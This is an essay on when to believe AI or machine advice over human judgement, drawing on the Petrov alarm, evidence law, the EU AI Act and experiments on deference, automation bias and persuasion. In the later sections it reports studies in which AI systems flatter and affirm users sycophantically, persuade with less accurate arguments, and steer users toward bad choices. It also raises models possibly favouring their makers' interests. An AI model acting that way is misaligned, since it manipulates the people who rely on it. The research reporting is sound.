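Suppose the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000 but never missed a real attack. After a warning, the odds of an attack would be about 1 to 100. If only one attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, but half of false alarms showed so few, the odds would fall by a factor of 25, to about 1 to 2,500. These figures are invented, and tension in 1983 may have justified a higher initial estimate. But with odds like these, someone could reasonably reject a warning even from a system that detects every attack.

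Petrov's story is weaker evidence than an accident report, because it comes largely from him and a retired Soviet general, and no full official inquiry is public. His superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation before doing anything irreversible. And he would not be famous if his judgement had made no difference, so his success is little evidence of how often officers in his position are right. The case does show what a person needs to overrule a machine well, since Petrov had a few minutes to think and a specific reason to doubt the warning. It doesn't seem to have led to a general rule in favour of human judgement, but Soviet engineers reportedly changed the system to cross-check its warnings against another satellite.

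### What could replace the oath and cross-examination

Courts have long tested a person's word by having witnesses swear to tell the truth and letting the other side question them. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asks what should replace the oath and questioning when the statement comes from a machine.

US courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, because the other side can't question the person who made it. They have mostly applied this rule only to statements made by people. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed prosecutors to use a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. The court held that the marker wasn't hearsay because a program had placed it. In Britain, Lord Arbuthnot has argued instead that evidence derived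 from a computer is hearsay, in a speech included in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

Roth thinks that neither exempting machines nor treating them as absent human witnesses solves the problem. Cross-examination can reveal that a witness is lying, speaking ambiguously, or mistaken about what they saw. A machine's output can similarly mislead because its makers designed it to deceive, because the output is unclear, or because its data or calculations are wrong. An oath doesn't address any of these problems, so she proposes other tests, depending on the machine. The opposing side could get access to the program before the trial and run it with different inputs. It could also see earlier outputs that contradict the one in court, question the programmers, or in some cases inspect the source code. Roth describes a murder case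 in which two DNA programs analysed the same evidence and disagreed about whether it linked the suspect to the crime.

Source code would reveal little about a language model, because what the model has learned is in billions of numbers that no lawyer can interpret. A court would learn more by running the model repeatedly to see, for example, whether its estimate for the bridge changes from 6 years to 11 when someone rephrases the question. Repeated runs would have helped the sub-postmasters less. They needed the error log, because a bug like the one at Dalmellington appears only after a particular sequence of keystrokes.

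Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to an AI system's conclusions when nobody testifies as an expert. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A party could try to avoid that test by presenting an AI system's conclusion through someone who only ran the system. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the drafters' example of an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

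The committee responsible for the rule published it for comment in August 2025 but declined to move it forward on 7 May 2026. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains the decision and a revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests checking

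- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case
- whether its output can be reproduced or audited
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing side has enough information about how it works.

Under the note, if nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that its method hasn't been shown to be reliable. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert show how the machine was trained and that its error rate is low. This seems a sensible compromise because it gives a test on known outcomes more weight than a fluent explanation, and the official should treat the system's 6-year record the same way. The note also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it, which is nearly the opposite of the English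 presumption.

One objection is that the rule describes machines in terms written for human experts. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) urged the committee to write separate standards for machines. Other critics worried that the rule would encourage parties to use AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

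The rule's scope is also hard to define. When the committee heard from experts in Boston on 15 October 2026, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

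### A duty to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, rather than deciding whether to believe the person or the machine. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

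These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The high-risk list includes safety components used in managing road traffic, but a system that only advises on the remaining life of a bridge may fall outside it.

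The power to override a machine is only as useful as the overseer's information. Petrov could use his because he knew how a nuclear war would probably start. A Post Office manager who was allowed to disregard Horizon but couldn't see its error log would have had little reason to do so. The EU's AI Act partly recognises this by requiring organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it can't ensure that those people have information the system lacks.

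### When a fixed rule is sound

A rule about whom to believe matters only when the person and the machine disagree. Let q be the chance that the machine is right in such a case. Let M be the loss from following the machine when it is wrong, and P the loss from following the person when they are wrong. Always following the machine costs (1 − q) × M per disagreement on average, and always following the person costs q × P. So the machine should have priority over the person if

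q > M / (M + P).

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting on the machine's evidence is justified only if the machine is right in more than 10/11, or 91%, of disputes. In the invented Horizon figures, it was right in only half, even assuming every thief denied the theft.

A decision-maker could also judge each dispute separately. If wrongly trusting the machine is as bad as wrongly trusting the person, always following the machine is better when the machine is right more often than case-by-case judgement. It can be better even when the machine is right slightly less often, if the time spent deciding makes things worse. For example, a pilot who stops to deliberate over a TCAS instruction to climb may lose the time needed to do so. Petrov had longer to decide, and he had information that made his judgement of the missile warning better than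 a general rule.

Someone also has to know q, which requires records of past disputes that show who was right. q has to stay roughly the same, so the machine and the set of questions can't change much. There also has to be a way to discover mistakes after the rule is in force, which the Post Office's prosecutions lacked.

Open-ended advice does not meet these conditions well. An advisory AI system might answer questions about both girders and employment law, and its q could be very different for each. Its maker may replace the model before anyone has measured q for either. An official usually has days to ask follow-up questions, so there is less reason to give up judging each case. The bridge decision also lacks the coordination problem that the pilots faced. These are equally good reasons to reject a rule that the engineer's view always prevails.

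Restricting the rule to one kind of question helps but requires more data than a department might expect. At the accuracy assumed earlier, the system and the engineer disagree on 26 bridges in 100, so a test on 20 bridges would produce only about five disputes. Estimating q to within 10 percentage points would take about 82 disputes, which would require about 320 bridges that both advisers had assessed.

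The department could more easily adopt a fixed rule about what to do next. For example, if either the engineer or the system gives a bridge less than eight years, the department could ban lorries and have a different engineer inspect it within a month. A false alarm would then lead to a detour and an inspection fee, and the department wouldn't have to decide in advance which of them is more often right.

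## What happens when people defer to machine analysis?

Most people who ask an AI system for advice have no rule about when to follow it, so they must decide how far to change their minds. Psychologists measure this with the judge–adviser experiment. A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate, sees advice and then gives a final answer. The researchers control the advice and what the judge believes about its source.

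Suppose the bridge official first guesses that the bridge has 10 safe years left, reads the system's estimate of 6 and settles on 7. The official has moved 3 of the 4 years towards the system:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (7 − 10) / (6 − 10) = 0.75.

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. Whether a weight of 0.75 was wise depends on how accurate the official and the system are.

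The average weight people give to advice can hide deference. It is 0.5 if every official in a department moves halfway to the system's estimate, but also if half of them adopt the estimate and the rest ignore it. The measure is also undefined when the advice matches a person's first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. It therefore misses the effect of agreement, which may make people much surer of their guess.

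Most of the early experiments used human advisers. According to the summary in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), participants usually moved only part of the way towards the advice, and how far they moved depended on what they already knew, how expert the adviser seemed and what was at stake.

### Aversion and appreciation

The first comparisons of human and computer advisers seemed to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when it had made fewer mistakes than a person. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both findings can be true, because the participants in Logg's study had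 not watched the algorithm make mistakes beforehand.

Many people still preferred human advice in 2024. In the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 US participants responded to predictions for the S&P 500, an index of US shares, and tended to prefer those from human analysts.

In many of these studies, the advice was little more than a number with a label. A language model can also generate arguments for its number and replies to objections, so the older findings are a poor guide to how people respond to its advice.

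### Stated trust and actual influence

In a study published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, asked more than 1,250 people whether they would rather get investment advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. The participants then made an investment decision, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change their decision, with real money at stake. They gave the AI's advice as much weight as the human's, according to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*.

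In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2024) reported similar results from two experiments with 716 people, but those with strong preferences made better use of advice from the source they preferred. Participants played 32 rounds of an investment game in one experiment and 26 in the other, according to a poster by Musso and Kappes (2023), so the result doesn't depend on a single choice.

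The same gap appears in moral advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, by Landes, Francis and Everett, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but language models persuaded them just as well. The system can therefore still influence an official who dislikes it, and a survey of officials' attitudes won't show how much the system affects their decisions. To measure that, the department would have to record what officials thought before they saw the system's answer.

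In other experiments people preferred the AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final analysis included 572 people, counting the human advisers. Participants found the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92, where d is calculated in nearly the same way as Hedges' g) and more sycophantic (d = 0.63). The human advisers had no special knowledge and wrote an average of 65 words, compared with 525 for the AI, so this was an easier comparison for the AI than one with professionals would be.

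The advice didn't clearly change how much people donated. The average donation was £25.80 after a conversation with the AI, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide, so the AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1 compared with no advice.

The AI's sycophancy may help to explain why it had so little effect. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named a figure, it suggested giving about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to each user's point of view. Someone who follows advice close to their existing view will change it only slightly, though the advice may reassure them.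 The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants who felt that an adviser agreed with them tended to think the adviser less manipulative.

People don't always look for agreement, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. They most often chose an adviser that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured (40% of selections). Participants were warier of letting an adviser act for them, rejecting all three 38% of the time, compared with 12% when choosing one to consult.

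Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, presented the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles: neutral and analytical, like a typical AI answer; structured and based on principles, like a financial planner's; and informal, like a post in an online forum. The 285 participants rated the expert style above the AI style on 9 of 10 measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The experiment had no human experts in it, so the result is about writing style rather than who gave the advice.

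The writing style affected participants' ratings more than the label did. With no label, the expert style beat the AI style on 8 of the 10 measures. Participants did think the AI-style text was better and fitted the situation more closely when it was falsely labelled as an expert's. If people are responding mainly to style, a developer can win their trust by changing how a model writes, without improving its advice. The participants rated short texts and made no financial decisions, so the experiment doesn't show how much style would affect those decisions.

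### Learning when not to believe

People could still come to trust an AI system about the right amount if they learned from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, a language model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested what participants had learned about the model.

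When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they didn't see the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues treat these two figures as equal, so people who weren't shown the answers had learned nothing useful about the model from four conversations with it.

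Participants relied heavily on the model at first, and less only when they saw it make mistakes. In the final experiment, people followed advice from language models 83% of the time and advice from human participants 65% of the time. A good record could also mislead them. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times was still persuasive when it argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation.

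The researchers had told the models which side to argue, whereas an ordinary advisory system would rarely be wrong every time. The questions were also hard for people. But the bridge official, like the people who never saw the right answers, gets no feedback. After a year of using the system, the official may feel sure it is reliable even though nothing has tested it. The test on old bridges would provide that feedback.

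People can follow an AI's advice without benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of these participants, 75% said they had followed its advice, but their well-being did not improve as a result.

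### Lost doubt

A person who can't answer a question can say so, then look for evidence or put off the decision. An answer from an AI system makes it easy to skip that admission. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested how often this happens. Participants saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

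In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and people with access to AI 9.2%, according to IBM Think. In the experiment that measured confidence with no money at stake, AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

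Some later experiments paid participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged them 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for "I don't know". In the first, people with AI were right 17% of the time and said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average. People without AI lost less than 3 cents per question, and anyone who always said "I don't know" would have lost nothing.

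Marcoccia and colleagues go too far in arguing that, because the advice was usually wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model fails on. If chatbots had been right about three-quarters of the time in their experience, a confidence of 76 was reasonable, and so was answering. Some newer models often answered most of these questions correctly, though all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest one. The experiments show how badly things can go when a system is wrong without warning, but they don't measure how often that happens.

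Still, the participants seem to have ignored a reason for doubt, which was that they couldn't check the answer. Capraro told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own but that here they seemed to hand over the whole judgement. But these experiments had no human advisers for comparison, and the investment experiments, which did, found no such difference. The speed of an AI's answers may contribute to this deference. Research by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, described in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, found that people believe advisers who respond quickly are more confident, whether or not they are.

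Higher stakes helped somewhat. When participants saw a reminder of the payments before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and they asked for advice less often. But people without AI declined 41%. Making the advice appear automatically, as many search engines now do, changed little. Before opening the system's report, the official could write down a first estimate, how sure they are of it and what evidence would settle the matter. The experiments didn't test this, but it would at least leave a record of any doubt the official had.

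### Missed errors

Automation bias can lead people to miss a machine's errors, and it gets worse as the machine improves. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 2 reports out of 100. An engineer who spends an hour checking each report will find one of these mistakes about every 50 hours. After a few weeks of finding nothing, the engineer will start to think a quick look is enough, and nothing will contradict this until a mistake gets through.

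In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases along with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnoses, while the others scored about 85%. If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by around 23 points. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, so training didn't fully protect them.

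The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap comes from the benefit of right advice. A group with no advice would have separated that benefit from the harm of wrong advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) included such a group. Participants chose between two investment funds, one of which was always cheaper overall, although this wasn't immediately obvious (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that recommended the better fund raised the share of right choices by over 20 percentage points compared with choosing alone, while one that recommended the worse fund lowered it by almost 30.

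These two figures give a rough idea of how accurate advice has to be before it is worth having. If right advice gains 20 points and wrong advice costs 30, then advice that is right with probability q breaks even when

20q = 30(1 − q), so q = 60%.

A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would improve decisions by 15 points on average, even though people also followed its mistakes. People can therefore miss some errors and still make much better decisions overall, so a department that counts only the errors will be misled.

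The chatbot had just as much influence when participants knew that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. In a study of 233 people reported in The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, participants made bad choices about five to eight times more often when an AI assistant promoted those choices. They still rated the assistant as very helpful, so user satisfaction scores would not have revealed the problem.

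The most dangerous errors may be on unusual cases. Both people and AI struggle with these, and IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes research suggesting that people are also more likely to be influenced by the AI in such cases. An engineer who has seen hundreds of ordinary road bridges can notice a strange estimate for one of them, but may not know what estimate to expect for a rare design.

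Employers can encourage too much deference to AI. In an experiment reported in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who went against an AI's recommendation, even when those people had worked harder and reached a better decision. Employees who expect this have a reason to accept an AI's figure even when it looks wrong.

A department could counter boredom and fear by planting errors. Each year it might slip 20 reports with known mistakes into the engineer's pile and reward the engineer for each one caught. If the engineer catches 14, they miss about 30% of mistakes of this kind. If the system makes 10 real mistakes in every 100 reports, about 3 will get past the engineer. The planted errors must resemble real ones for this to work, and someone must remove any that the engineer misses before an official acts on them.

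### Lost skill

People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it. The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in about 28% of examinations in the months before the centres introduced it, and in about 22% in the months afterwards.

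This was not a randomised comparison of doctors who used AI with doctors who never did, so the mix of patients, the workload or something else could also have changed. A few months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but become less attentive because they were used to the machine pointing things out. If so, a period of practice without it might restore their performance quickly.

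Beginners may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students who practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot did much better during practice than those without it, but scored 17% lower in a later exam where nobody had help. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answer. They did even better during practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. The harm to learning depended mostly on the tool's design, which is encouraging for anyone training young engineers.

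The loss can stay hidden for as long as the system works. On the earlier figures, the system and the engineer are right 97% of the time when they agree. If the engineer's accuracy slips from 80% to 70%, that figure drops only to 95%, which the official is unlikely to notice. The loss will become apparent to the official if the system goes down for a month or is used on a kind of bridge it handles badly, because the engineer will then make 30 mistakes in 100 instead of 20.

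Some lost skills don't matter. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but bridges are no worse, because calculators are reliable and a second one is always available. The skills worth protecting are those people need to catch the system's mistakes or to work without it. A department could have its engineers assess one bridge in five without the system, and compare their accuracy on those bridges from year to year. Those assessments would be somewhat less accurate, unless the engineers saw the system's report after committing to an answer.

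### Persuasion without accuracy

A developer can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In December 2025, *Science* published experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Arguments with a lot of information persuaded people most, but the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

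One reason may be that more claims give a model more chances to be wrong. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with three claims will be entirely right 73% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 12%. A reader who can't check 20 claims may still find the longer answer more impressive.

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. ChatGPT had no clear effect on donations in the malaria experiment, but Maier and colleagues had told it only to discuss the decision and stay on topic, not to raise money. It mostly agreed with whatever the user was already planning. A model's persuasiveness probably depends a great deal on its operator's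 instructions, which users usually can't see.

Warning people that an AI is biased does not seem to reduce its influence much. In a study reported in UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, about 2,500 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with help from an AI that the researchers had biased. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, whether it leaned left or right. The researchers told some participants about the bias before the task and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the effect.

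The form of the advice may be easier to change than the reader's attitude. In that study, the AI's live suggestions had more influence than similar ones presented as fixed text. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with a language model was much more persuasive than a one-line statement of its answer. So the official could read the system's written report without arguing with the system about it. If they have questions, they can ask for specific facts, such as the girder's measured thickness, and look them up. But people who are less open to persuasion will also resist good arguments.

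Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most strongly associated with success, and that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted best. A department can instruct the system to leave out compliments, though it can't do much about its officials' personalities.

### One error in many places

Engineers working separately make different mistakes, but if they all start using the same system, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a country has 1,000 bridges of one design, each assessed by an engineer, and each assessment has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 100 assessments will be wrong, and almost always between 70 and 130. If the engineers all rely instead on one system that has a 10% chance of misjudging the design, the average number of wrong assessments is still 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

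Shared errors are worse than separate ones when the damage grows faster than the number of errors. A region can cope with a few needless bridge closures, because traffic takes another route. If every bridge of the same design closes at once, there may be no other route, and there won't be enough contractors to strengthen them all. But once someone finds a shared error, the developer can correct it everywhere, whereas someone has to find and correct each human engineer's mistake separately.

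Financial advice already shows signs of this convergence. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the language models recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did, but these fluctuated almost as much over the long term. According to Portfolio Adviser's *AI investment advice could reduce returns by £42k*, most AI set-ups also responded less to differences between clients than the advisers did. The most cautious set-up's recommendations turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 after 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation.

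The human advisers were also biased, since they tended to recommend what they would have chosen for themselves. But their preferences differ, so clients of different advisers end up with different investments. If millions of savers took the models' advice, their investments would all be skewed in the same direction. This is only a plausible consequence, because the study compared recommendations and didn't examine effects on markets.

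A widely used system also changes how other advisers behave, because they can ask it the same question and see what their client will hear. Liu and Sinchaisri worked out what an adviser should do about this. Suppose the official gives equal weight to their own first guess of 10 years, the engineer's estimate and the system's 6. The engineer believes the answer is 12 and wants the official to end up there. If the official is certain to ask the system, the engineer has to say 20, because

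(10 + 20 + 6) / 3 = 12.

But if the official doesn't consult the system, saying 20 leads the official to (10 + 20) / 2 = 15. If the engineer thinks there is a one in two chance that the official will consult it, the best compromise is to say about 16. The official then ends up at roughly 11 with the system's advice or 13 without it, so neither result is 12.

Liu and Sinchaisri also had 69 people make forecasts in a game about running a city. When participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, they still gave their own first guess about a third of the weight. Adjusting one source's advice to offset the other's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average. But the researchers knew the right answer in the game. An engineer who exaggerates to offset the system's estimate may be offsetting the better one, and the official will see only a strangely high number. An engineer has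 less reason to exaggerate if the department keeps every estimate and later scores it against what happened.

Buying systems from several companies is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because different models often make the same mistakes. A government with a system as widely available as Japan's Gennai could have people make some decisions of each type without AI, to see whether they increasingly differ from decisions made with it. It could also publish a register of the errors that users report. The sub-postmasters who used Horizon would have had a much better defence with access to such a register.

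### Ignoring advice that is right

Mistakes caused by following a machine attract more attention than mistakes caused by ignoring one. If an official closes a sound bridge on an AI system's advice, people can blame the system, but if the official ignores a correct warning and a girder cracks, they will probably blame the steel, the weather or the last inspection.

The second kind of mistake may be just as common. Formulas have clearly beaten experts in many more studies than experts have beaten formulas, and in the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people made an AI's results worse by overruling it. An official who is not an engineer has even more to lose. Suppose the official's own guesses are typically wrong by 6 years and the system's by 2, and the errors are unrelated. This is how the official's final answer would do at different weights of advice:

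| Weight of advice | Typical error of the final answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the system) | 6.0 years |
| 0.3 | 4.2 years |
| 0.75 | 2.1 years |
| 0.9 (the best weight) | 1.9 years |
| 1 (adopts the system's estimate) | 2.0 years |

The official loses almost no accuracy here by deferring completely, while moving only 30% of the way more than doubles the error. The figures would be very different for the engineer, who would be giving up an accurate estimate.

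Experts tend to give advice too little weight. Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters relied less on an algorithm than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. *Why don't we listen to experts?*, from Lancaster University, suggests that people in medicine or engineering may want to trust their own expertise over any advice when making decisions. It also warns that people with less ability are more at risk of using bad advice. A campaign telling everyone to be more sceptical of AI could therefore help laypeople a little but make experts less accurate.

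Algorithm aversion can lead people to switch to a less accurate adviser, even when the system they abandon did make a mistake. If the system gets 10 bridges in 100 wrong and the engineer gets 20 wrong, an official who abandons the system after its first error and relies only on the engineer will have twice as many errors. An error is a good reason to find out what went wrong and whether the current bridge has the same problem, but it justifies switching advisers only if the other adviser makes fewer errors.

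People may also dismiss a machine simply because it disagrees with them. Researchers at the University of Michigan asked 482 US adults about personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports that an AI's agreement made people surer of their choice, but its disagreement didn't make them significantly less sure. Participants also found the AI more machine-like when it disagreed and were less interested in using it again. These dilemmas had no right answer, so dismissing the AI's disagreement wasn't necessarily a mistake.

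*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment with 440 people in which conflicting advice lowered people's confidence, and confidence fell further among those who rejected the advice. So an official who overrules the system may feel uneasy afterwards, and could take that unease as a prompt to look for the fact that would settle the question.

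For many people, the alternative to an AI adviser is no adviser. King's College London notes that fees erased much of human advisers' advantage over the AI tools. A saver with £2,000 may not find a professional willing to take them on, and a small town with one old footbridge may not be able to pay for an engineer every year. For them, an AI adviser that is somewhat too cautious could still be much better than none.

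## Can an adviser be trusted when nobody can check its work?

An adviser is most useful to someone who knows much less than the adviser does, but that person is also the least able to check the advice. Even if the official can't follow the reasoning, they can measure how accurate each adviser is by testing it on old bridges. But many questions have no old cases to test on, and future systems may give answers that the engineer can't follow either.

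### Hard to find or hard to check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check, so it doesn't matter who supplied them or why. Someone with a pencil might need a long time to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but if an adviser suggests 89 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check. A mathematical proof can take years to find, but a program can check it line by line if the author writes it in a suitable form. Predicting how wide a crack will be next month takes skill, but anyone with a ruler can check the prediction then.

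Other answers stay hard to check. Suppose a minister asks whether to spend the next 30 years replacing old bridges or strengthening them. By the time the results are known, the minister will have left office and the AI system will be obsolete. Nobody will see what the other policy would have achieved. People may not agree whether the chosen policy worked, because some will care more about safety and others about cost.

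The official can check only part of the 6-year estimate before deciding. Someone can measure the girder today, but the official won't know whether the forecast was right until 2032, long after the decision.

### The case for AI advisers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thinks that reliable AI advisers could greatly improve decisions, even in areas where experts rarely agree, such as foreign policy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that people could test and inspect an AI system more thoroughly than they can a person. For example, they could score it on a huge number of predictions or compare it with systems built by people with different politics.

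Shulman's main example is COVID-19. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion, so spending $100 billion a year on prevention would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point. He suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have played down the first cases to protect their careers, and that an honest AI adviser could have given them cover to report the outbreak. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. Shulman thinks a president with a trusted adviser could have overruled the agency.

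Governments could also have ordered much more vaccine before the trials finished. Politicians were afraid of looking foolish if they paid for a vaccine that failed, but they could have pointed to the AI's advice in their defense. Ignoring the advice would have been riskier. If voters had known that a reliable system recommended buying early, a leader who refused would have looked much worse when the lockdowns dragged on. Shulman thinks that if even 5% of voters took such advice seriously, the effect on politics could be enormous.

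The example shows how valuable good advice would have been, but it assumes the advice would have been good. Shulman knows which decisions turned out badly, whereas an adviser in January 2020 would have had to distinguish this outbreak from the many that came to nothing. He says the people who understood vaccines best tended to believe faster development was possible. Governments had access to that advice but couldn't easily tell whose advice was best. An official who can avoid blame by citing the system also has less reason to check it.

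Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. An opposition party might ask its own AI how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that most people would find this appalling, and that voters could ask their own advisers who was to blame for the delay. That check would work only if voters wanted an accurate answer, and he acknowledged that people often prefer news that supports their side.

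Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for analysing decisions, makes a similar case for "AI intellectuals", systems that would answer the broad strategic questions people now take to commentators and consultants. He wants them to earn trust through consistent performance that others can verify. He points out that the commentators he trusts most rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, and an AI system could do the same. He expects most prominent people would refuse to have their judgement tested, whereas anyone with access to an AI system can test it.

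Gooen thinks that trust should grow gradually. People could start with a system that is somewhat better than the best human analysts, and use it to help decide whether to build a more capable one. But he also doubts that many people would notice. Decision-makers already often ignore forecasters with good records, even when their forecasts are relevant. If he is right, the politicians Shulman describes might suffer very little for ignoring reliable advice.

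### Advice about the adviser's maker

Shulman worries about people asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI. If it recommends a rule that would suit OpenAI, the user can't easily tell whether the rule is good or whether the company's interests influenced the answer. An official could also ask a rival company's system, but that is only a good check on advice that would help one company at the expense of another. All AI companies might gain from light regulation, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all recommend it and all be biased in the same direction.

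In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that if governments all had trustworthy AI advisers, they would recognise the same dangers and could agree on how to avoid them. But he notes that the companies building these advisers have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks from AI. He also expects "truth-washing", in which many groups claim to be building truthful AI and outsiders struggle to tell which claims are true.

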